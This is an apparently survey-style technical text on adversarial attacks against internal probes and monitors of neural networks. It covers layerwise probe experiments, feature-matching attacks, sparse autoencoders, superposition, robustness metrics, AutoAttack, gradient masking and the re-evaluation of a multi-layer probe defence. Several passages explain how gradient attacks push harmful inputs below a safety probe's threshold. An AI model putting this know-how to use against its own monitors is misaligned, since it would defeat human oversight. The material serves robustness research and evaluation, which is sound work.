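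FGSM and PGD need little change to attack two other probe designs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains its attention probe from three random starting points and averages the scores. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the same attack applies, and any gain in robustness depends on how much the direction that lowers the score differs among the three probes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance probes, which measure how the entries of the activation vary together across a text. Their score is quadratic in the activations, so the gradient varies from point to point, but it is smooth and easy to compute.

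## What happens to probes at each layer during an attack

The perturbation from an output attack passes through every layer, so it changes every layer's activations at least slightly. Whether a probe's reading also changes depends on the probe's layer and the direction it reads.

### Output attacks and class probes

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) provide the clearest measurements in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They took a ResNet152 image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and trained a linear probe on the activation at each layer to predict the image's class. They then ran 128 attacks on the full classifier, each aimed at a particular wrong class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

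On unaltered images, the probes' accuracy rises from layer to layer, much as Alain and Bengio found on ResNet-50. On attacked images, accuracy is only slightly lower at most layers, then collapses at the last few. The probes assign the attacker's class a low probability through most of the network, and this probability rises only at the very end. For example, when an attack makes the classifier label a dog as a car, most of the intermediate probes still output "dog".

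The last-layer probe's failure is expected, because the probe does almost the same job as the classifier's own final layer, and an attack that fools one will usually fool the other. It is more interesting that few of the probes on earlier layers fail too, though the sample is too small to rule out modest losses there. With 128 images, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The early probes are also less accurate to begin with, so they have less accuracy to lose.

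Probe accuracy can collapse suddenly in the last layers even if those layers aren't unusually fragile. Suppose the first block's activation shifts by 1% of what it would take to flip a probe's decision, and each later block enlarges the shift by 10%. After 25 more blocks the shift is 11% of what is needed, after 40 it is 45%, and it passes 100% only after 49. Accuracy changes only when a decision flips, so it would stay flat almost to the end while the scores moved the whole way. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes this kind of gradual drift, in which the features of attacked images move from the correct class to the wrong one over many layers. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore record the probes' scores as well as their accuracy.

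### Probes for shape and colour

Poupart and colleagues tested probes for simple visual concepts instead of classes. They used the vision encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and a set of fruit and vegetable photographs in which two annotators had labelled colours, shapes and backgrounds. The researchers trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each concept at each layer. They then attacked a fruit classifier built on the encoder, using an iterative version of FGSM, and tracked the probes' outputs at each step.

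An attack that pushed the classifier to label a picture of a lemon as a tomato gradually lowered the output of the "ovaloid" probe at layer 11, the last layer, and raised that of the "sphere" probe. The "sphere" probe's output did not change at layers 0 and 6. The opposite attack, from tomato to lemon, made "sphere" disappear at layer 11. An attack from lemon to banana left "yellow" unchanged at all three layers, as one might hope, since both fruits are yellow.

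These results fit the idea that an attack replaces the concepts of one fruit with those of another and leaves the concepts they share unchanged. But the study is qualitative and uses only a handful of images. It also doesn't give a clear unit for its perturbation budget of ε = 3, which would be about 1% of the range on the 0–255 pixel scale but no limit on a scale from 0 to 1.

A probe trained on the label "sphere" may have learned to recognise tomatoes, oranges and other round fruits instead of roundness, because shape and type of fruit go together in a collection of fruit pictures. Its rise at layer 11 would then only reflect the change in the classifier's answer. The banana test can't distinguish these possibilities, because "yellow" should stay the same whether the probe reads colour or fruit. Poupart and colleagues say they are not fully confident that their probes measure the intended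 concepts, and they suspect that the late appearance of "sphere" may be an artefact of the labels. A probe for something unrelated to the type of fruit, such as the background, would be a useful control. If that probe's output also changed, the attack would be doing more than exchanging one fruit's properties for another's.

Both studies find that early and late probes disagree on attacked images, and both propose using that disagreement as a warning sign.

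### How much of the activation changes

A probe measures an activation along one direction, or along one per class, and misses everything else. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared whole activations instead. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes the activations of a set of clean images as the rows of a matrix *X* and those of the attacked versions as the rows of *Y*, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The linear version is

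CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the attack preserves the pattern of similarities among the images, and close to 0 if the two patterns have nothing to do with each other. Rotating all the activations or rescaling them by a common factor has no effect on it.

The experiments used 20-step PGD against a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and against ResNets on two small subsets of ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. In ordinary networks, the similarity between clean and attacked activations fell almost to zero by the final layer. It stayed high in the early layers, up to a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets.

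The activation as a whole therefore starts to change well before the last few layers, where Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes failed. The two studies used different networks, but their results are compatible because CKA responds to change in every direction, while a probe's accuracy falls only when a change carries the activation across that probe's boundary. Cianfarani and colleagues also mention earlier work showing that CKA can miss the deletion of components that matter a great deal for accuracy, so high similarity at an early layer doesn't guarantee that an attack has left a particular probe there unaffected.

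In networks trained on attacked images, clean and attacked activations stayed similar until about the last ten layers. Even though most layers barely changed, the CIFAR-10 network classified only 44.2% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 87.6% of clean ones.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) found the change at a similar depth in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*. They used t-SNE, which arranges activations on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together. For each layer, they counted how many attacked images lay nearer to their own clean version than that clean version lay to any clean image of another class. In a wide ResNet with twelve residual blocks, nearly all attacked images met this test in the early layers. Almost none did after the ninth block at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or after the tenth at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.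 The collapse comes earlier under the ℓ∞ budget because it allows perturbations more than three times as long in ℓ2 terms.

In their second network, which an evolutionary algorithm had designed, the count dropped sharply at an early layer under the ℓ∞ attack, recovered almost completely a few layers later, and then fell to zero. An early disturbance therefore does not always persist into the later layers. Both findings need some caution because distances on a t-SNE map are only a rough guide to distances between activations, and the study has only one trained network of each design. When the researchers retrained the models, they could not reproduce the results of the pretrained wide ResNet.

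### Attacking the probe at one layer

In a second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised each perturbation to fool the probe at one layer instead of the classifier, then measured the accuracy of the probes at all the other layers. They did this for layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, with 512 attacks at 8/255.

Probe accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero every time. It also fell at nearby layers but changed little at distant ones. Attacks on early layers mainly affected early probes, and attacks on middle and late layers mainly affected the probes in those parts of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split of the layers into three groups and call the effect "adversarial layer de-correlation".

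The middle-layer probes that kept most of their accuracy under the output attack fell to zero accuracy when an attack targeted them directly. They had stayed accurate under the output attack because its objective didn't include making the probes fail.

Why doesn't an attack on an early probe carry through to a late one? The late layers do receive the disturbed activation, but they may make little use of the direction that the early probe reads. In the notation of the previous section, each probe's score has its own gradient with respect to the pixels. Call these gradients *g*₁ for the attacked probe and *g*₂ for another probe at a different layer. An FGSM step that lowers the first score changes the second, to first order, by

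−ε · *g*₂·sign(*g*₁)

If all entries of *g*₂ have the same size, the second score does not change when the two gradients agree in sign at half of the pixels, and it falls by a tenth of the largest drop an attack aimed at it could cause when they agree at 55%. Two probes can therefore be equally easy to fool but need quite different perturbations.

This is also why the experiment does not show that the layers would resist a joint attack. If three probes, one from each part of the network, have gradients with independent signs, an attack on one has no systematic effect on the other two. But the attacker could instead move each pixel in the direction that lowers at least two of the three scores. For any one probe, this lowers the score at three quarters of the pixels and raises it at the rest, so the score falls half as far as it would if the attack targeted that probe alone. If that is enough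 to flip each probe's decision, a single perturbation of the same size flips all three.

Fooling every probe at once gets harder as the number of probes grows, but only slowly. With 50 independent probes, the same majority rule moves each score by about 11% of its maximum, compared with about 2% for random noise on a CIFAR-10 image. Gradients in a real network are not independent, which can help or hinder the attacker. Neighbouring layers share most of their computation, so a perturbation that fools one probe often helps fool the next. But where two gradients point in opposite directions, the attacker cannot lower both scores at once.

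Fort and Lakshminarayanan give one piece of evidence about attacking many layers together. When they averaged the class scores of all the layers in a pretrained network, the average lost its accuracy under attack at a budget of around 3/255, about the same as for the last layer alone. This does not prove that every probe failed, because an attacker can beat an average by making a few layers extremely confident in a wrong class. They then combined the layers in a less exploitable way as a defence, which should be judged by how well it withstands attacks on all the layers together.

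### Copying another image's activation

The attack by Sabour and colleagues, which makes an image's internal representation mimic that of a target image, goes further than fooling a probe. At a chosen layer, it minimises

‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*ₜ)‖₂ while keeping ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ within the budget

where *x* is the original image, *x*′ the altered one and *x*ₜ the target. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a collection of attack software, calls the results "feature adversaries", in contrast to "label adversaries" that only change the class. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Sabour and colleagues also turned the attacked activations back into pictures, and the pictures looked like the target image.

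An attack that moves an image's activation at a chosen layer close to a target image's activation threatens every linear probe at that layer, including probes the attacker has never seen. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a probe's scores on the altered image and the target differ by at most ‖*w*‖₂, the norm of the probe's weight vector, times the remaining distance between the two activations. If the activations are close enough, the probe gives nearly the same output for both images.

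Matching the target's activation at the chosen layer also affects later layers, which compute their activations from it. A perfect match would make all later activations identical to the target's, so every later probe would give the same output as it does for the target. A real match is imperfect, and later layers may enlarge the remaining difference. Still, an attack that moves the whole activation at a middle layer can change everything after it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attacks on middle layers left late probes mostly unharmed, but those attacks had to move the activation only far enough to fool one probe, so they don't show that late probes would withstand a change to the whole activation. Layers before the chosen one don't have to match the target, and probes there may still reflect the original picture.

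The attack in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* has a similar objective but can use any activation as its target, so an attacker can choose from a vast number of targets at any layer.

### A vision-language model and its features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and people can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it.

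Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, trained sparse autoencoders on LLaVA-Next, an open model that answers questions about images. It combines a CLIP image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Each autoencoder has about 32,000 features, with about five active on average. The researchers used PGD to alter images so that the model would favour a different class in its answer, then looked at which features had changed.

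The difference between the clean and attacked activations usually involved hundreds of features, not the hoped-for short, readable list of old-class features switched off and new-class features switched on. The features that changed most seemed random and had no clear connection with the target.

For comparison, the same paper moves an image from one class to another without an attack by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations to the image's activation. About 20 dictionary features reproduced most of this vector's effect on the model's answers, and those features did correspond to the two classes. PGD on the pixels did not seem to change the model's answers through this small set of features.

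The result comes from a short appendix that covers one prompt and gives neither the budget nor the number of images. The autoencoders were also trained only on ordinary images and captions. If an attack pushes an activation outside the region covered by that training, they may break it down into many unrelated features because no better reconstruction is available. The hundreds of changes might then be due to the dictionary's limits as much as to the attack.

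The perturbations also worked poorly with prompts other than the one used to find them. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports the opposite for an attack that passes gradients only through a vision-language model's image encoder. The encoder's activations don't depend on the prompt, so changing them can affect the answer to any prompt. In the paper's examples, the attack worked with two prompts and on larger models of the same family, which have similar encoders. But the paper demonstrates this with only two examples, and changing an object's identity took a larger budget than changing one of its attributes.

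Layer depth also matters. When Rajaram and colleagues set all the activations at the image positions to zero, the model's descriptions degraded catastrophically if they did so in early layers, but negligibly after layer 12. By then, the information had moved to the text positions. The output of a probe that reads image positions in the second half of such a model could therefore change sharply under an attack, or not at all, without indicating much about the model's answer.

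### Do attacks use meaningful features?

The fruit and autoencoder experiments match two sides of an older dispute about why adversarial examples exist. In the fruit experiment, an attack aimed at "tomato" raised a concept that belongs to tomatoes, which fits the view that attacks activate patterns that indicate the target class. In the autoencoder experiment, an attack on the model's answer changed hundreds of features that seemed unrelated to the target, which fits the view that attacks exploit accidents of the trained network that carry no information about the world.

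Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made the best-known case for the first view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) computed from an image *x*. A feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is positive, where the class label *y* is 1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each image. A probe's score is a feature in this sense, and the average after perturbation is the probe's average margin under attack. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image datasets contain many features that are useful but not robust. These features predict the class well, but small perturbations can reverse them, and people can't make sense of them.

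In the main experiment, researchers altered images slightly so that a classifier would assign each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels. As Cai (2019) reported in the news outlet Synced, the network reached good accuracy, although the perturbations were the only link between the training images and their labels. The perturbation that makes a classifier label a dog as a cat must therefore contain something that real pictures of cats also contain.

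If a model relies on features that people can't recognise, human-labelled probes have a problem even before an attack. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A probe for "round" might be easy to understand and accurate on clean images, yet miss the patterns that changed the network's prediction from "lemon" to "tomato".

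Several research groups published responses in *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. But the experiment shows only that some perturbations contain useful patterns, and Preetum Nakkiran's response described adversarial examples that behave like plain bugs. Different attacks on the same network may therefore produce different kinds of adversarial example.

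Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raised a different objection, that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the usefulness of features only in networks that learn from labelled images. They reasoned that a real feature of images should also help networks that learn in other ways. They built one version of CIFAR-10 containing only the non-robust features of a standard classifier and another containing only robust ones. Like the attack by Sabour and colleagues, their method optimises one image until its activation matches that of another.

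Li and colleagues then trained networks on each version by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and trained the network to match different views of the same image, fill in hidden parts of an image, or remove noise. For each network, they trained a linear probe to predict the class and divided its accuracy by that of a probe on a network trained on the original images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. When Ilyas and colleagues tested only ordinary training, the corresponding figures were 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one method of training.

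Their attacks support this. Perturbations transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even with the same architecture. They also attacked a single frozen network using either a classification loss or a loss for matching views of an image, and raising one loss had only a limited effect on the other. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found something similar across layers, but here both losses depend on the same backbone's output. An attack on the classifier's answer may thus have little effect on a probe at the same layer if the probe reads different information.

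The disagreement is partly about what counts as a real feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept any pattern that predicts the class in new photographs, while Li and colleagues also require it to be useful to networks trained in quite different ways. Someone who wants to know why one classifier changed its answer can accept both results, because a shortcut that works for only one kind of training can still control a network trained that way. Li and colleagues' reply matters more for anyone who hopes to learn about the world, or about networks in general, from the features that attacks reveal. It is also a reason to recheck a probe's behaviour whenever the backbone has been trained by a new method.

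### Interference between features

A third explanation suggests how an attack could raise a meaningful concept by changing hundreds of unrelated ones. Neural networks seem to store more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. The directions of the features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the activation as a sum of directions *v*ᵢ, each multiplied by a strength *a*ᵢ. If the directions have length 1, a probe along *v*ⱼ returns

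*v*ⱼ·*h* = *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ·*v*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. On natural inputs, most strengths are zero and the sum is small. An attacker can make it large. Suppose 200 unrelated features each overlap with the "sphere" direction by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.05. The "sphere" probe's score then rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, although the feature for spheres has not changed.

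On this account, both the fruit experiment and the autoencoder experiment could be right. A probe shows the concept that the attack strengthens, while a sparse autoencoder shows the many small feature changes that strengthen it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use the same mechanism to explain why perturbations look like noise. The features that an attack changes may share nothing except their overlap with the target. They add that the effect can build up because each layer passes its distorted features to the next. In their reinterpretation of the experiment with wrong labels, a new network could learn from the perturbations because they contain mixtures of individually useful features.

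Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea that superposition can cause adversarial examples in small linear networks that force many classes through a narrow layer. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those that the theory predicted. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which in a linear network is the best direction for an ℓ2 attack with or without superposition. A more telling prediction is that when class directions overlap, an attack from one class to another also alters inputs that belong to unrelated classes, whereas with directions at right angles it would alter only the inputs that count as evidence for those two. As the arrangement of features became more alike in different networks, the share of attacks that transferred between them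 rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers report similar patterns in vision transformers to which they had added a narrow layer, and they regard superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples.

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition directly in toy networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, except when the features fell into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on attacked inputs also reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a small image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They cannot set the amount of superposition in a real network, so the evidence that it causes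 vulnerability there, or that it explains what happened to the features in LLaVA-Next, is circumstantial.

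## How attack strength is measured

When a probe keeps its accuracy under attack, it may be robust, or the attack may have missed perturbations that would cause errors. The two are hard to tell apart because nobody can try every allowed perturbation. In the earlier ReLU example, a study that used only FGSM would have reported that the probe was robust.

### Allowance and effort

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends starting with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For a safety probe on an image model, the threat model might be that the attacker wants a harmful image to score below the probe's threshold, knows every weight in the backbone and the probe, and may change each colour value by up to 8/255. The number of steps, step size, restarts and loss are not part of the threat model, but determine how thoroughly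 the researcher searches for a successful attack within it.

A probe that withstands every perturbation of 2/255 may well fail at 8/255, so changing the allowed perturbation size changes what is being measured. At a fixed size, more search effort, such as more gradient steps, gives a better estimate of robustness. One perturbation within the limit that flips a decision proves that the probe is vulnerable on that input, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust there. The robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value. Carlini and colleagues see little reason to limit effort, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

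They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. For example, the defender may keep random numbers secret if they are drawn afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to the network's output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

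An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines thirteen defences, describes the usual procedure. The researcher looks for a loss on which gradient descent could succeed against that defence, chooses a method of minimising it, and revises both after each failed attempt.

### Measuring the outcome

Suppose a probe classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack flips 45 of those 90. The robust accuracy is 45%, because the probe still classifies 45 of the 100 inputs correctly. The attack success rate is 50% if it counts only inputs the probe originally got right. Papers differ on whether to count the others, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy and the counting rule.

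Both numbers depend on the perturbation budget ε. Weak and strong attacks all succeed on every input when ε is very large, and all fail when it is tiny. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber et al., 2019) therefore chose ε separately for each model so that the best attack left about half the inputs correctly classified.

Another option is to find the smallest ε that flips each decision and report the median. This value is also an upper limit, since a better search may find a smaller perturbation. Brendel and colleagues developed an attack that starts at a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary back towards it. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, its median perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for an established attack, which made the network look nearly three times as robust.

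A monitor's accuracy doesn't show how its errors divide between missed inputs and false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) notes that a detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it raises no false alarms, or useless if it flags many natural images. AUROC under attack and recall at a fixed false-positive rate give more information. Recall can fall to zero while AUROC stays high, as an earlier example showed, so the two metrics can rank two attacks differently.

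The table uses invented scores to show this. Ten harmless inputs have scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. The operator flags anything above 9.5, so the false-positive rate is 10%. The attacks change only the scores of five harmful inputs.

| Attack | Scores of the harmful inputs | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Attack A | 9.1, 9.2, 9.3, 9.4, 9.4 | 0.90 | 0% |
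| Attack B | 0, 0, 14, 15, 16 | 0.60 | 60% |

For example, two attacks might target a probe that scores five harmful and ten harmless inputs. Attack A moves all five harmful scores just below the detection threshold, but they stay above nine of the ten harmless scores. Attack B pushes two harmful scores below all the harmless ones and leaves the other three unchanged. B is the stronger attack by AUROC, but A does more damage in practice because the probe then misses all five harmful inputs instead of two.

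Recall is meaningful here only because the threshold was set before the attack. If a researcher moved it to 9.05 after seeing the results of Attack A, the probe would again catch all five harmful inputs and flag only one harmless one. An operator can't choose a threshold after seeing an attack's results, and an attacker who knew the new threshold could try to push scores below it. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold using clean data. They should also report which class they perturbed, because an attacker who wants to overwhelm the operator with false alarms would raise harmless scores rather than lower harmful ones.

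### A baseline of random noise

Suppose a probe's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% under PGD, and to 62% under random noise of the same size. The probe is fragile, but following the gradient lowered its accuracy only 2 points more than random noise did. Without the noise test, a researcher would probably attribute the whole 35-point drop to the gradient direction.

Random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε stays within the same ℓ∞ budget as FGSM, but its ℓ2 norm is only about 58% as large because most values move by less than ε. Noise that moves every value by exactly ε, with a random sign, matches FGSM in both norms.

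Random search should also get about as many attempts as PGD, which evaluates the model many times. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, roughly match the number of random samples to the number of queries the attack makes. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 samples per input. Even with that many samples, random search should be much weaker than a gradient attack. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 pixel values, FGSM moved the score by 55 times the typical random shift, while the best of 10,000 random draws would move it by only about four times. If random noise flips decisions that PGD could not, something is wrong with the PGD attack.

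### AutoAttack

PGD can fail because a researcher chose poor settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two common causes. It combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every model.

The APGD-CE component is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped increasing. After each halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

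APGD-DLR uses the same algorithm with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the three highest class scores for a correctly classified input, the basic form of the loss is

DLR = −(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

Multiplying every class score by 1,000 leaves the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss unchanged, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as in the earlier example of an overconfident probe. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% under APGD with DLR loss. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

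FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class instead of maximising a loss within a fixed budget. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it is useful when a defence's gradients are unusable. On another CIFAR-10 defence, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while the best gradient-based component reduced it only to 32.3% and FAB had no effect.

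AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds, which lowered the measured accuracy of one defence to 18.5%. Counting this way matters because two attacks can have similar success rates but succeed on different inputs. Croce and Hein tested 49 models without random components and, for all but one, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

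Researchers can apply AutoAttack to a probe that chooses among several classes, like those in the layer experiments. The DLR loss needs at least three scores, so it does not apply to a yes-or-no probe, which has only one. The attacker can follow the gradient of that score instead, and AutoAttack's automatic step size, FAB and Square Attack would still be useful. The objective of any attack on a probe must include the probe's output, since running AutoAttack on the classifier alone is only an output attack.

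### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without eliminating adversarial inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes. The defence may contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or its computation may be so deep that gradients vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

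"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked defences that use rounding by running the real computation forwards but using a smooth approximation to propagate gradients backwards. For randomised defences, it averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation.

Some checks for masking need only a few extra runs. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not converged. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Another check is to increase ε, which should raise the success rate. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. If a probe still seems to do better than guessing at that budget, that is evidence of a faulty attack.

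A transfer test attacks the defended model with perturbations computed on a similar model without the defence. Perturbations computed from the defended model's own gradients should be more effective, so gradient masking is a likely explanation if the transferred ones work better. Researchers can also plot the loss around an input, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example and the other at a right angle to it. A spiky surface suggests that small gradient steps will get stuck.

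A defence can pass many such checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside a network. Its inventors had found none of the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%. The noise had made the network easier to fool, but PGD without averaging missed many of the successful perturbations.

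### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more direct check, which tests the attack on a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. For each test image, they sample some points well inside the allowed region and others exactly at distance ε. They compute the frozen network's last-layer activations for all of them and train a linear classifier, in effect a linear probe, to tell the two groups apart. If it separates the groups perfectly, every point at distance ε is an adversarial example for the original image.

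The test then runs the attack being examined on this new classifier. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 95%. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attacks used in the original evaluation failed the test.

In one case, the attack scored only 4% because a coding error let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the error and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, which raised the score to 100%. The corrected attack also cut the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

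An attack can pass this test and still give a misleading result. One of the two attacks that passed pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it corrected some of the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on the original images. For the other attack, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random search found them for more than 75% of images. Researchers therefore need to report the success rate of random search alongside the attack's score. To adapt the test to a probe on a middle layer, they could train the planted classifier on that layer's activations.

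### A defence built from probes at many layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based a defence on their finding that an attack on one layer's probe has little effect on probes at distant layers. Their model receives four copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. Linear classifiers at many layers each score the possible classes, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

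CrossMax is meant to prevent one layer's extreme scores from determining the answer. Suppose four layers give dog and car the scores (3, 1), (4, 1), (2, 1) and, because an attack has changed the last layer's output, (0, 50). A plain average gives 2.25 for dog and 13.25 for car. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves (0, −2), (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−50, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest value across the layers, which is already zero for both classes. Finally, it takes the third-highest value for each class, which is 0 for dog and −2 for car, so the answer is dog.

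Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three of these models and reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models at 8/255. The models had not been trained on attacked images. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five percentage points above the best result on a public leaderboard.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the published code to train a smaller version of the defense, then attacked it with increasing effort. The table gives its accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 8/255.

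| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD, transferred from a simpler aggregation | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best combination of two attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because it took more steps, which helped against the random changes to the image. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations against that simpler model, and applied them to the real defence. CrossMax takes the final value for each class from one layer, and it can switch layers suddenly as the image changes, which may explain why gradients through the average were more useful.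 The maximum over tokens in a language-model probe works in much the same way.

Next, they averaged the gradients over random draws and then strengthened the attack further, with up to 100 draws per step. The last row also includes a separate attack based on APGD and counts an image as broken if either attack succeeds. Most of the accuracy that seemed to survive AutoAttack disappeared, even though the perturbation budget did not increase.

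Existing checks could have exposed the problem. With the original evaluation code, the attack passed the planted-example test on only 60% of images, and the loss surface had many tall spikes. The surface became much smoother when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random choices, and partly smooth when they averaged over them.

With 100 images, the final figure of 10.9% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, on top of the variation between runs. Sampling error of that size could not explain the fall from 61.8%.

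This result also shows that a perturbation of the same size can fool enough layers at once to change the combined answer, which the attacks on single layers did not establish.

### When the attack breaks its own rules

The first version of the re-evaluation reported that its attack reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero, but the attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. It ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. They could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds.

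Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from the corrected attack. The new code saves the attacked images to disk, and a separate script evaluates them against the original defence and data. A similar script would be useful in probe studies because an attack with a faulty projection step can make any probe look weak.

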